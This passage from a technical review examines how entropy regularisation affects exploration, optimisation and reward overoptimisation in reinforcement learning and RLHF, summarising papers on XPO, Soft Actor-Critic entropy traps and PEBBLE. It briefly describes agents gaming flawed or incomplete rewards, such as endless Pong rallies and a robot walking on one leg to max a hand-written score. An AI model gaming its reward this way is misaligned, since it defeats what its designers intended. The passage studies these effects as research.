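With 10 correct and 990 wrong responses, this ceiling on entropy is 5.3 nats at 50 per cent accuracy and 3.1 nats at 90 per cent. With 100 correct and 900 wrong responses, it is still 5.2 nats at 90 per cent. Raising the reward therefore means losing some entropy, but less is lost when there are many correct responses.

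### How entropy speeds up the search

Theory does credit entropy with making the search easier. Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and let the policy's only parameter be z, the log-odds of the better response, which has probability p. The slope of the maximum-entropy objective is

p(1 − p)(1 − αz).

Without entropy, the slope is p(1 − p), which is almost zero when the policy is nearly certain, even of the wrong response. Gradient training then hardly changes the policy. The entropy term multiplies the slope by 1 − αz, which is large when z is very negative. The table gives the results for a policy that starts at z = −5, where it produces the better response 0.7 per cent of the time. For small steps, training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

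| Temperature α | Training time to reach an even split | Final probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 35 | 73% |

The last column shows the bias that comes with this speed. Entropy also changes how fast training converges. At α = 0, the probability of the worse response shrinks only in proportion to 1/time. At a positive temperature, the distance from the optimum eventually shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time, which is much faster in the long run. That factor depends on αp(1 − p) at the optimum, which falls from 0.2 at α = 1 to 0.001 at α = 0.2, so a temperature low enough to make the bias negligible also removes most of this advantage.

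In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) credit Ahmed and colleagues (2019) with showing, in simulated control, that entropy makes training more efficient and stable by changing the optimisation landscape. They also list several proofs of sharp convergence rates for regularised policy optimisation, including one by Mei and colleagues (2020). These proofs assume exact or unbiased gradients, or a uniform limit on the error in the value estimates. They concern how fast a policy reaches the optimum of a given reward, so they apply equally when a learned reward overrates the response at that optimum. If the reward model scored two responses the wrong way round, entropy would speed up the move to the worse one as much as it would have sped up the move to the better one under correct scores.

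### Randomness without direction

Entropy is much less suited to information gathering. The softmax depends on each response's score, not on how much evidence supports that score. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) therefore calls this kind of exploration undirected.

Suppose responses A and B have the same score, but people have labelled A 100 times and B never, so B's score is a guess. The entropy term gives each a probability of 50 per cent at every temperature. An uncertainty bonus adds to each score an amount that shrinks with the number of labels n, for instance 1/√(n + 1). The table shows the softmax at α = 0.5 with this bonus added and with it subtracted.

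| Labels for B | Probability of B, entropy only | With uncertainty added | With uncertainty subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 24 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding the bonus directs the raters' effort to B until they have labelled it as often as A. Subtracting it suits a frozen reward model, because nobody will correct the model's guess. Xiong and colleagues prove guarantees for this cautious version in offline training. Whether to add or subtract the bonus therefore depends on whether new labels are coming, and an entropy term doesn't contain that information. Raising α would make a low-scoring response more likely whether it is unlabelled or raters have already rejected it 100 times.

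Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) show in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* how much reward this can lose. They study an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options by a softmax of their average rewards so far. Suppose one option always earns 0.5, while the other earns 1 with probability 60 per cent and otherwise nothing. The algorithm tries each once, then uses the temperature α = 1/(4 log t) in round t. In 40 per cent of runs, the better option earns nothing on its first trial. The probability of choosing it in round t is then 1/(1 + t²), which falls so quickly that in 68 per cent of those runs the algorithm never tries it again. About 27 per cent of all runs therefore stay with the worse option for ever.

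The algorithm can provably settle on the worse option if the temperature α falls faster than 1/(2 log t) from the start. If α falls too slowly, the algorithm explores too much. With a gap of 0.1 between the options' average rewards, α must fall roughly as fast as 0.1/log t, or the algorithm chooses the worse option too often even if it knows both averages exactly. This rate is faster than 1/(2 log t), so no steadily falling temperature works well here.

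Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' remedy uses the equivalence between sampling from a softmax and choosing the option with the highest estimated reward after adding a random Gumbel shock of size α to each estimate. They replace α with C/√n, where C is a constant and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option, so rarely tried options receive larger shocks. Over T rounds, the regret (the total loss compared with always choosing the best option) then grows with the square of log T instead of in proportion to T.

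Undirected exploration can be enough when good options are plentiful. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) assume m options with unknown success probabilities, where the share of options within ε of certain success is proportional to ε. They prove that a softmax with falling temperature has regret of order m + T/m over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With about √T options, the regret is of order √T, which is close to the best possible. When the softmax does not choose the option that currently looks best, it mostly chooses another good one.

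Overman and Bayati suggest, by analogy, that this is why simple reinforcement learning works for language models that already solve a problem fairly often. The analogy fits samples from a trained model, but not samples from the uniform policy that the entropy term pulls towards.

The failure that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found also does not carry over directly to policy gradients, where a single unlucky trial does less damage. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) points out that a gradient method changes its parameters less when it has not selected an action, and reports that this ensures convergence to the best action.

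### Fresh labels under a KL penalty

Developers who collect labels during training often use randomness to vary the responses raters see. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million existing comparisons and added 1.4 million during training. Raters compared responses generated by different versions of the model and at different sampling temperatures.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call it passive exploration when the policy's own randomness is the only source of variety. They analyse an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which repeatedly samples two responses, obtains a comparison and retrains the policy. For β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with only two responses in which this method can remain at least 1/8 below the best KL-penalised objective for

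½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. At β = 0.05 this is 6 rounds, and at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The cause is a reference policy that almost never produces the better response. If it does so once in 270,000 tries and the response leads by one unit of reward, the best policy at β = 0.01 produces it almost always. But raters can't prefer a response that they have never seen.

An entropy term would help in this two-response problem. With α = β, the joint optimum takes the square root of the reference probabilities, so the rare response would appear about once in 520 tries even before any labels arrived. In free text, the same flattening faces the counting problem.

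Xiong and colleagues instead sample the two responses from different policies. The main policy maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty. The exploring policy maximises uncertainty relative to the main one. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. If v is the difference between the two policies' average features, the uncertainty is proportional to

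√( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v ), with Σ = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, z is the difference in features within a pair, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. If n pairs have differed by one unit along a single feature, the uncertainty along it is 1/√(λ + n), which is the bonus in the table when λ = 1. The exploring policy may move away from the main policy only as far as the extra information justifies the KL divergence.

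Getting within ε of the best objective with this method requires on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The constant γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. The initial data need not cover good responses, although Xiong and colleagues' guarantee does require such coverage without the exploring policy.

There is no exact formula for the uncertainty of a neural network, so the experiments used substitutes. In the main experiment, a large reward model labelled the comparisons in place of raters and also scored the results. Offline DPO with 77,000 comparisons reached a score of 2.15. A hybrid run with the same number of comparisons, 52,000 of them fresh, reached 2.67. But the second response in each fresh pair came from the reference policy, so this run tested fresh labels and not directed exploration. An offline method that labelled its own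 samples with a learned reward reached 2.59, achieving most of the hybrid run's gain over offline DPO without any fresh labels.

Zhao and colleagues show that passive exploration can be very efficient if the reference policy is good enough. Their method labels a first batch of responses from the reference policy, fits a reward model, and computes the best KL-penalised policy. It then labels a second batch from that policy and refits the reward model on both batches. Their coverage assumption says that two candidate reward models that nearly agree on the reference policy's responses can't disagree much elsewhere. The coefficient D² measures how much the squared disagreement can grow. In notation with β, the two batches need on the order of

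D²/β² and 1/(βε)

labels, leaving out factors for the range and complexity of the rewards.

Earlier analyses required 1/ε² labels, so cutting the gap ε to a tenth took 100 times as many. Here it takes only ten times as many in the second batch, because of the KL penalty. A reward error of size δ shifts the policy's log-odds by δ/β, and the loss in the objective is β times a divergence that grows with the square of this shift. The loss is therefore of order δ²/β instead of δ. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound suggests that the faster rate applies only once ε is below roughly β, so it helps least at the small values of β that developers use.

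The two theories agree once we account for coverage. In the example with one good response in 270,000, D² is about 270,000. Zhao and colleagues' result formally also covers entropy regularisation, which is the case of a uniform reference policy. For text, however, a uniform policy would fill the first batch with random tokens, and two reward models that agree on random tokens may still disagree widely on sentences.

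### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues' remedy for passive exploration, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to DPO. In each round, it samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and obtains a comparison. It then chooses the policy that minimises

−Σ log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ) + κ Σ log π(ỹ).

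The first sum is the DPO loss, in which y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. The second sum is over responses ỹ from the reference policy, and κ sets its weight. Minimising this sum lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy, leaving more for others. On average it equals a constant minus κD(π_ref ‖ π) per response, so XPO favours policies that diverge from the reference policy. The DPO loss counteracts this where comparisons have established that the typical response is better, and has little effect where there are no comparisons.

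The method follows the principle of optimism, acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. If that view is correct, the policy earns a high reward, and if not, the new label corrects the view. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward minus the value of the best policy. For a typical response with a known reward, a lower log π therefore implies a higher estimate of that value.

Xie and colleagues assume that the candidate policies include the optimum and that their probability ratios to the reference are bounded. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds needed for a gap of ε is proportional to C/ε², up to logarithmic factors and the range of the rewards. The coefficient C, called coverability, measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all the candidate policies, whereas D² depends on the reference policy. In the two-response problem, C is at most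 2 however rarely the reference produces the better response, so the exponential dependence on 1/β disappears.

In practice, the guarantee is much too loose to be a usable estimate. For free text, C could be as large as the number of possible strings unless the candidate policies have a lot in common. The bound also grows with exp(4R), where R is the range of the rewards, and this factor is about 485 million at R = 5.

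Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with another model instead of human raters. After three rounds, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO without the extra term. They caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so gains of about 2 points are weak evidence.

### The General Exploratory Bonus

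Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theory behind such bonuses fails. It fits the reward model to the comparisons while also rewarding it for a high value of

max over π of [ E(r) − β D(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The bonus is meant to raise the scores of responses that nobody has compared. But adding a constant to every score can also increase the bonus, without affecting exploration. With some other divergences, the bonus does harm. Under the forward divergence D(π_ref ‖ π), for example, it becomes the reference policy's average of log(π/π_ref), which is highest when the policy equals the reference.

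Li and colleagues require a bonus to push harder towards a response the less often earlier policies have sampled it. Their General Exploratory Bonus meets this condition for a family of divergences. With the ordinary KL penalty, it takes the form

κ Σ π_ref(y) u(π(y)),

where u is any suitable positive function that falls as the policy's probability rises. One choice is u = 2 − π. If the reference gives three responses 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the bonus pushes their probabilities down with strengths proportional to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the rarest gains relative to the others. Li and colleagues show that XPO and two similar methods, SELM and VPO, are special cases as programmed. Their criticism therefore applies to the earlier theory more than to the working algorithms.

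The condition refers to all earlier sampling, but the implementation uses the fixed reference policy instead. The bonus therefore measures novelty rather than uncertainty. If the reference produces responses A and B equally often, both get the same bonus even if people have labelled only one of them, and 100 new labels for a rare response would not reduce its bonus.

The main experiment ran three rounds on two language models, again with a reward model as the rater. The table gives win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty.

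| Method | Mistral (%) | Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Bonus from the earlier theory | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

The second row matches the first, as expected from the proof. The order of the other methods changes between the two models, and most differences are smaller than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues reported.

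A test on mathematics gave a clearer result. Li and colleagues kept only the 12,000 training problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. A test problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The average across three benchmarks was 56.9 per cent for DPO and between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent with the bonus. Novelty should help most under these conditions, because correct answers were rare and wrong ones received no credit. With a learned reward, the bonus would also lead the policy to rare responses that the reward model overrates.

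## Experiments in simulated control

Theory does not settle how much entropy regularisation helps in practice or how often it does harm. Simulated robots and video games are good places to measure both, because the simulator can compute the true reward even when the agent never sees it. Most experiments train agents directly on that true reward. In a smaller group, the agent never sees the true reward and trains on a reward model fitted to comparisons.

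### Too little and too much randomness

The first version of Soft Actor-Critic did not tune α automatically. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) fixed α at 1 and multiplied the reward by a constant, which has the same effect as dividing α by that constant. They varied the constant on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motor commands. With a small constant, the policy stayed nearly uniform and hardly used the reward. With a large one, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy then became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor local optimum. A value in between gave faster learning and a better final result.

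The best reward scale was 5 (a temperature of 0.2) for Ant and three simpler robots, 20 (0.05) for the version of Humanoid with 17 motor commands, and 10 (0.1) for the version with 21. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that this scale was the only setting they had to tune.

They also trained a deterministic variant, which dropped the entropy terms and explored by adding fixed noise to its actions. It performed about as well as the full algorithm on every task except the hardest, the 21-command Humanoid, where its results varied widely between random seeds. Randomness was useful mainly during training. On Ant, the trained policy generally earned more reward when it always took its average action than when it sampled.

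Later results on the same family of robots are similarly uneven. In a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, Soft Actor-Critic averaged 9,336 on Humanoid, compared with 5,632 for TD3, an algorithm that also reuses old experience but has no entropy term. On Ant, the two were within one standard deviation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TD3 averaged 3,569 and Soft Actor-Critic 2,483. The algorithms differ in other ways, so the gaps do not measure the effect of entropy alone.

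### A smoother optimisation problem

The usual explanation for why entropy helps is that a random policy tries more actions. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this is the only reason by removing the need for sampling. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, with a small reward in a second corner and a larger one in a third. The grid is simple enough to calculate the exact gradient of expected return, which accounts for both rewards whether or not the agent happens to reach them.

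Gradient training still ended at the smaller reward from about 25 per cent of random starting points. With an entropy term that faded during training, the share fell to zero. To see why, Ahmed and colleagues moved the policy's parameters a short distance in many random directions and recorded how the objective changed. Around the poor solution, the objective was almost flat, and no sampled direction improved it. A valley of worse policies lay between the poor solution and the good one. When they added entropy, many directions improved the objective, and a path opened between the two solutions. The two-response example in the theory of exploration showed the same effect.

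In the experiments with simulated robots, they fixed the standard deviation of the noise in the motor commands instead of varying α. This standard deviation determines the policy's entropy, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 2.3 nats of entropy per command. They evaluated each trained policy with the noise switched off.

| Robot | Effect of more noise during training |
|---|---|
| Hopper | Faster learning; final reward 2 to 8 times higher |
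| Walker | Faster learning; final reward 2 to 8 times higher |
| HalfCheetah | Somewhat faster learning; similar final reward |

On Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate was ten times larger when the policy's standard deviation was 1 than when it was 0.1. The curvature of the objective fluctuated less under the noisier policies, so larger steps were safe. On HalfCheetah, which has similar mechanics, noise barely affected the curvature. Ahmed and colleagues point out that studying only Hopper and Walker would have led to a different conclusion about entropy.

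These robot experiments used a fixed noise level, so the agent received no reward for entropy. They support the claim that randomness makes training easier, but they don't test what happens when the agent is rewarded for future entropy.

### An entropy trap

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that valuing future entropy can make an agent choose certain failure. In their example, the agent takes two actions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

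An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and then picks an action near zero. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the value of each state is α log Z, where Z is now an integral over actions. The good state has a window of width 0.2 in which actions are worth taking, and actions outside it contribute almost nothing. In the bad state, the whole range of width 2 is equally acceptable. Without discounting, the two values are therefore

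V(good) ≈ 1 + α log 0.2 and V(bad) = −1 + α log 2.

At α = 1 these are −0.61 and −0.31, so the state that always fails has the higher value. The two values are equal when α = 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.87.

| Temperature α | V(good) | V(bad) | Probability of choosing the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 85% |
| 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 42% |
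| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 21% |

This is a small example of the counting problem. Good actions make up a tenth of the range, so the reward for the good state must be higher by α log 10.

Soft Actor-Critic did worse than expected from the table. Its policy is a bell curve, which can't split its probability neatly between the two halves of the range, and Zhang and colleagues found that it settled in the middle of the wrong half. A bell curve also fits the window badly. The policy learned in the good state had a standard deviation of 0.027, narrow enough to avoid the −20 penalty. Its entropy was therefore about −2.2 nats, compared with −1.6 for a uniform distribution over the window, which further lowers the value of the good state.

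The trap occurs only if the return includes entropy from later steps. If the entropy bonus applied only to the current step, the first decision would be between expected rewards of about 1 and −1, and at α = 1 the best policy would choose the good state 88 per cent of the time.

Lowering α removes this trap, but others are still possible. At α = 0.2, a common setting, an inferior outcome that is always available still scores higher if its reward is less than 0.46 below that of the good one. This margin grows when a task requires precision in several commands at once. A drone that has to keep each of four rotor speeds within a tenth of its range loses 4 log 10 = 9.2 nats of entropy at every step, equivalent to 1.84 units of reward at α = 0.2.

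### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. They start from any decision problem with continuous actions and choose a state s in which to mislead the agent. Between s and each state s′ that can follow it, they insert an extra state with two ranges of actions. Actions in the first range, of width w₁, continue to s′. Those in the second, of width w₂, end the episode with a reward that the designer of the trap chooses. If the two ranges have long-run values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the inserted state is

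α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) ).

By adjusting the widths and the final reward, the designer can give this expression any value. The next step runs the softmax backwards. For the best maximum-entropy policy in s to be some chosen policy π, the action values must be

Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s).

The designer sets the inserted states to produce exactly these values. Since V(s) stays the same, nothing changes in the states that lead to s. A small extra reward for continuing, (1 − γ)V(s′), offsets the discounting from the additional step, so the policy that maximises ordinary reward also stays the same.

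Repeating this in every state gives the main corollary, that any such problem has an extended version in which the best ordinary policy earns as much as before, while the best maximum-entropy policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem. Better exploration or longer training would not help, because the bad policy is optimal for the maximum-entropy objective.

The proof has a gap when several actions lead to the same next state. The construction adds one extra state for each next state, so it can't make the agent favour one of those actions over another. This matters little for robots, where slightly different commands usually lead to slightly different positions. A larger limitation is that the theorem only establishes that traps exist. In the proof, a designer who knows α places them, and how often they arise in real tasks is an empirical question.

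### Comparisons with PPO

Zhang and colleagues compared Soft Actor-Critic at α = 0.2 with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience and had no entropy term in these runs. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds on six tasks.

| Task | Better algorithm |
|---|---|
| Steer a fast vehicle back onto a curved track | PPO |
| Fly a four-rotor drone along a line | PPO |
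| Walk with a four-legged robot | PPO |
| Swing up and balance a two-link arm (Acrobot) | Soft Actor-Critic |
| Reach a goal behind a wall (Obstacle2D) | Soft Actor-Critic |
| Hop forward on one leg (Hopper) | Soft Actor-Critic |

Soft Actor-Critic learned to fly a simplified version of the drone, in which the agent controls only the overall thrust and the forward tilt. In the realistic version, where the agent sets all four rotor speeds independently, Soft Actor-Critic failed every time while PPO succeeded. Precision matters much more in the realistic version, so the failure fits the theory, although the task is also harder in other respects.

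To test for the trap directly, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value network on the same experience but without entropy. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, this network gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered back and braked. The soft values were high over a broad region of actions that took the vehicle further off course. PPO had learned the action that the second network favoured. Because both networks learned from the same data, this comparison is stronger evidence of the trap than the difference in scores alone.

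The same distortion helped on the other three tasks. In Obstacle2D, a wall stands between the agent and its goal, and moving straight towards the goal earns reward until the agent reaches the wall. PPO's policy centred on the space in front of the wall, and its noise shrank until the agent could no longer find a way round. Entropy kept Soft Actor-Critic's policy wide enough for the agent to find the ends of the wall. In Hopper, the plain values at one stage of training favoured a stable pose, whereas the soft values favoured leaning forward, which was riskier but eventually led to better hopping.

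### Switching entropy off where it misleads

If future entropy causes the failures, removing it in the affected states should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. At each state, it samples several actions and compares their values under two networks, one that includes future entropy and one that doesn't. If the values differ too much, the policy update uses those without future entropy. The update always keeps the current step's entropy, so in these states the variant replaces the full maximum-entropy objective with an entropy bonus.

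| Algorithm | Vehicle | Drone | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The variant roughly halved the drone's losses and made its results far more consistent. On the vehicle, the improvement over automatic tuning was less than half a standard deviation, so it could be due to chance. Performance on Hopper fell only slightly on average but varied much more between runs. A similar switch also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues offer the switch as a diagnostic, not a practical method, because it is unrealistic to compare the two sets of values reliably when there are many motor commands.

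Automatic tuning of α, which still sets one temperature for all states, improved performance on the vehicle but worsened it on the drone and Hopper. It did not outperform PPO on the three precision tasks.

Some of Soft Actor-Critic's failures on robots may have simpler causes. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) studies legged robots in simulators that run many copies of a task in parallel, and identifies three other problems. Initial exploration is badly calibrated when the action range has no limits, value estimates become biased when the program mishandles episodes that stop at a time limit, and information about rewards spreads too slowly on rough ground. The paper also reports that automatic tuning of α improved stability and final performance. These problems could explain part of the loss on the four-legged robot, but they explain the vehicle and drone results less well, since changing only the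 treatment of entropy raised the average score there.

### Entropy as a safety margin

The tendency to avoid states with few good actions can also be useful. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which an agent must never enter certain failure states. They call an action viable if, after taking it, the agent can still avoid failure forever. In a state with n viable actions, a safe policy has entropy of at most log n. The maximum-entropy objective includes future entropy, so it draws the agent towards states where many viable actions remain.

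The paper's first example is a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge and the goal on the right. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −1. A fence blocks moves over the cliff, so an agent next to it has three moves instead of four, and the maximum entropy there falls from 1.39 to 1.10 nats. At a low temperature α, the most likely path runs close to the edge. As α rises, the path moves further from the edge and takes longer to reach the goal. In the limit where only entropy counts, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner instead of the goal.

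Most tasks have no barrier that prevents failure, so the designer has to penalise it instead. Without entropy regularisation, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy perfectly safe. With entropy regularisation this is impossible, because the softmax gives every action some probability. However, Massiani and colleagues prove that for any temperature α, a sufficiently large penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. The most likely action in each state is then safe. As α rises, the required penalty increases, and any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small. The required penalty also grows quickly with the number of steps between an unsafe action and the resulting failure, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

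This explains why the two studies seem to disagree about entropy. In both, the maximum-entropy objective favours states with many acceptable actions. Behind the fence, those are the states far from danger. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the failure state allows the most freedom of action, and a reward of −1 is too weak a penalty to offset that at α = 1. If failure earned −10, the agent would prefer the good state up to about α = 5.

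Massiani and colleagues then trained Soft Actor-Critic at different temperatures on two standard tasks. They tested each policy by taking its most likely action and adding random noise to the motor commands, for 100 episodes per temperature. In the first task, a pendulum starts upright and earns reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle its weak motor cannot hold. Falling past 90 degrees is penalised. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. In the second task, Hopper, agents also became more robust but moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

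In these experiments the agent avoids failure, but it may give up a lot of return to do so. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem concerns a different kind of robustness, that of the return to changes in the reward. The experimental result also depends on a correct penalty, and a learned reward that underestimates how bad a failure is has the same effect as a penalty that is too small.

### Rewards fitted to comparisons

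Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that agents could learn such tasks without access to the true reward. Throughout training, people compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds. A reward model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, scored each moment so that the preferred clip had the higher total, and the agent trained on these scores. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

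Christiano and colleagues trained the simulated robots with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy and normally relies on this limit to preserve exploration. They expected the limit to be inadequate when the reward keeps changing, so they added an entropy bonus of 0.01, or 0.001 for a swimming robot. The bonus was the only setting of the reinforcement learning algorithm they adjusted. For Atari games, they kept the standard bonus of 0.01.

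Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The same entropy coefficient therefore had more weight in Atari, where one nat of entropy was worth 0.2 standard deviations of the reward, compared with 0.01 for most of the robots.

The experiments also removed a source of distortion that entropy can make worse. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, which gives the agent information about the goal. The experiments replaced these endings with a penalty, so all episodes had the same length. This also ruled out the problem seen in the five-position chain.

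Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks. Those trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually precedes success.

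The seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic comparisons, agents came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human feedback, with 5,500 comparisons per run, usually performed similarly to synthetic feedback or slightly worse. Human feedback beat ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, because raters rewarded progress towards overtaking before the agent had managed to pass a car. Across both domains, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

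One variation shows overoptimisation where it is easy to measure. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The entropy bonus did not prevent this failure, but continuing to collect comparisons did, because raters could then judge the behaviour the agent had adopted.

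### Reusing experience when the reward changes

Christiano and colleagues avoided outdated scores by choosing algorithms that learn only from fresh experience. The latest reward model scored each new batch of behaviour, and the agent discarded old batches. This approach is robust, but the agent needs far more experience.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used Soft Actor-Critic, which stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Each stored step includes a reward, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. PEBBLE therefore uses the new model to recompute every reward in the buffer. This significantly improved performance on a four-legged walking task, although the value network still needs further training before its estimates reflect the new rewards.

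PEBBLE contains two kinds of entropy. The first is the ordinary policy entropy of Soft Actor-Critic, which counts towards future value. Lee and colleagues left all the algorithm's settings unchanged. The second is state entropy, which measures how widely the agent's visited states are spread, and PEBBLE uses it only in a short opening phase before any comparisons. For 10,000 steps, the agent earns an intrinsic reward of

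log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

the logarithm of the distance from its current state to the k-th nearest state in the buffer. It therefore gains by reaching unfamiliar positions.

A robot that sends random commands to its motors has high policy entropy but low state entropy, because the commands largely cancel out and the robot twitches in one place. Clips of this twitching give raters little to compare. After the opening phase, the clips show more varied behaviour, so the first comparisons are more informative.

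Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and ran each experiment ten times. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. Their reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, which used PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks.

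These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the temperature, because PEBBLE differs from the earlier method in its use of old experience, its opening phase and its choice of clips, as well as in its treatment of entropy. The opening phase also improved the PPO version on two of the three locomotion tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the maximum-entropy objective.

Lee and colleagues also acted as raters themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach Hopper to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on a flawed, hand-written reward reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both. In this case, the learned reward was closer to what people wanted than the hand-written one.

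### Varying the temperature under a learned reward

Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report how their results depend on α. Studies that vary it under a learned reward appear to be rare in simulated control, even in 2025 and 2026. Recent work on the temperature usually uses a given reward. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), for example, studies robots that must learn without regular returns to a starting position and can stop moving for long periods. If the average reward does not improve from one period to the next, its method sets α to a fixed value and pauses automatic tuning until performance rises again. This rule would not detect overoptimisation of a learned reward, because that reward keeps rising.

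An experiment could test whether the entropy trap sets in at a lower temperature when a reward model understates the differences between outcomes. Suppose the model ranks every outcome in Zhang and colleagues' example correctly but halves the differences between them, as it might after training on careless raters. The temperature at which the agent starts to prefer certain failure then falls from 0.87 to 0.43. At α = 0.5, the best policy would choose the good state 42 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent. Rescaling the scores to a fixed spread, as Christiano and colleagues did, corrects this uniform shrinkage, but it would not help if the model understated only the difference that matters.

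The tools for such a study already exist. A scripted teacher can supply thousands of comparisons at no cost, and researchers can add any errors they choose to its answers. They can then train agents at several temperatures and plot the learned reward against the true one, which is rarely possible with language models.

The results would still apply only partly to text. The simulated robots have at most 21 motor commands. An Atari controller has 18 possible inputs, so each choice has at most 2.9 nats of entropy, compared with 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At α = 0.2, the good option needs a lead of 0.46 units of reward in the entropy trap, but about 22 in the earlier example of a single good ten-token string. The agents also start from random behaviour, without a pretrained reference policy or a KL penalty.

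## Experiments on language models trained with a learned reward

Language models have no equivalent of the simulator's true reward. Only people can judge whether a summary is good, and tracking quality throughout a training run takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, and later studies did the same.

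### The rise and fall of the gold score

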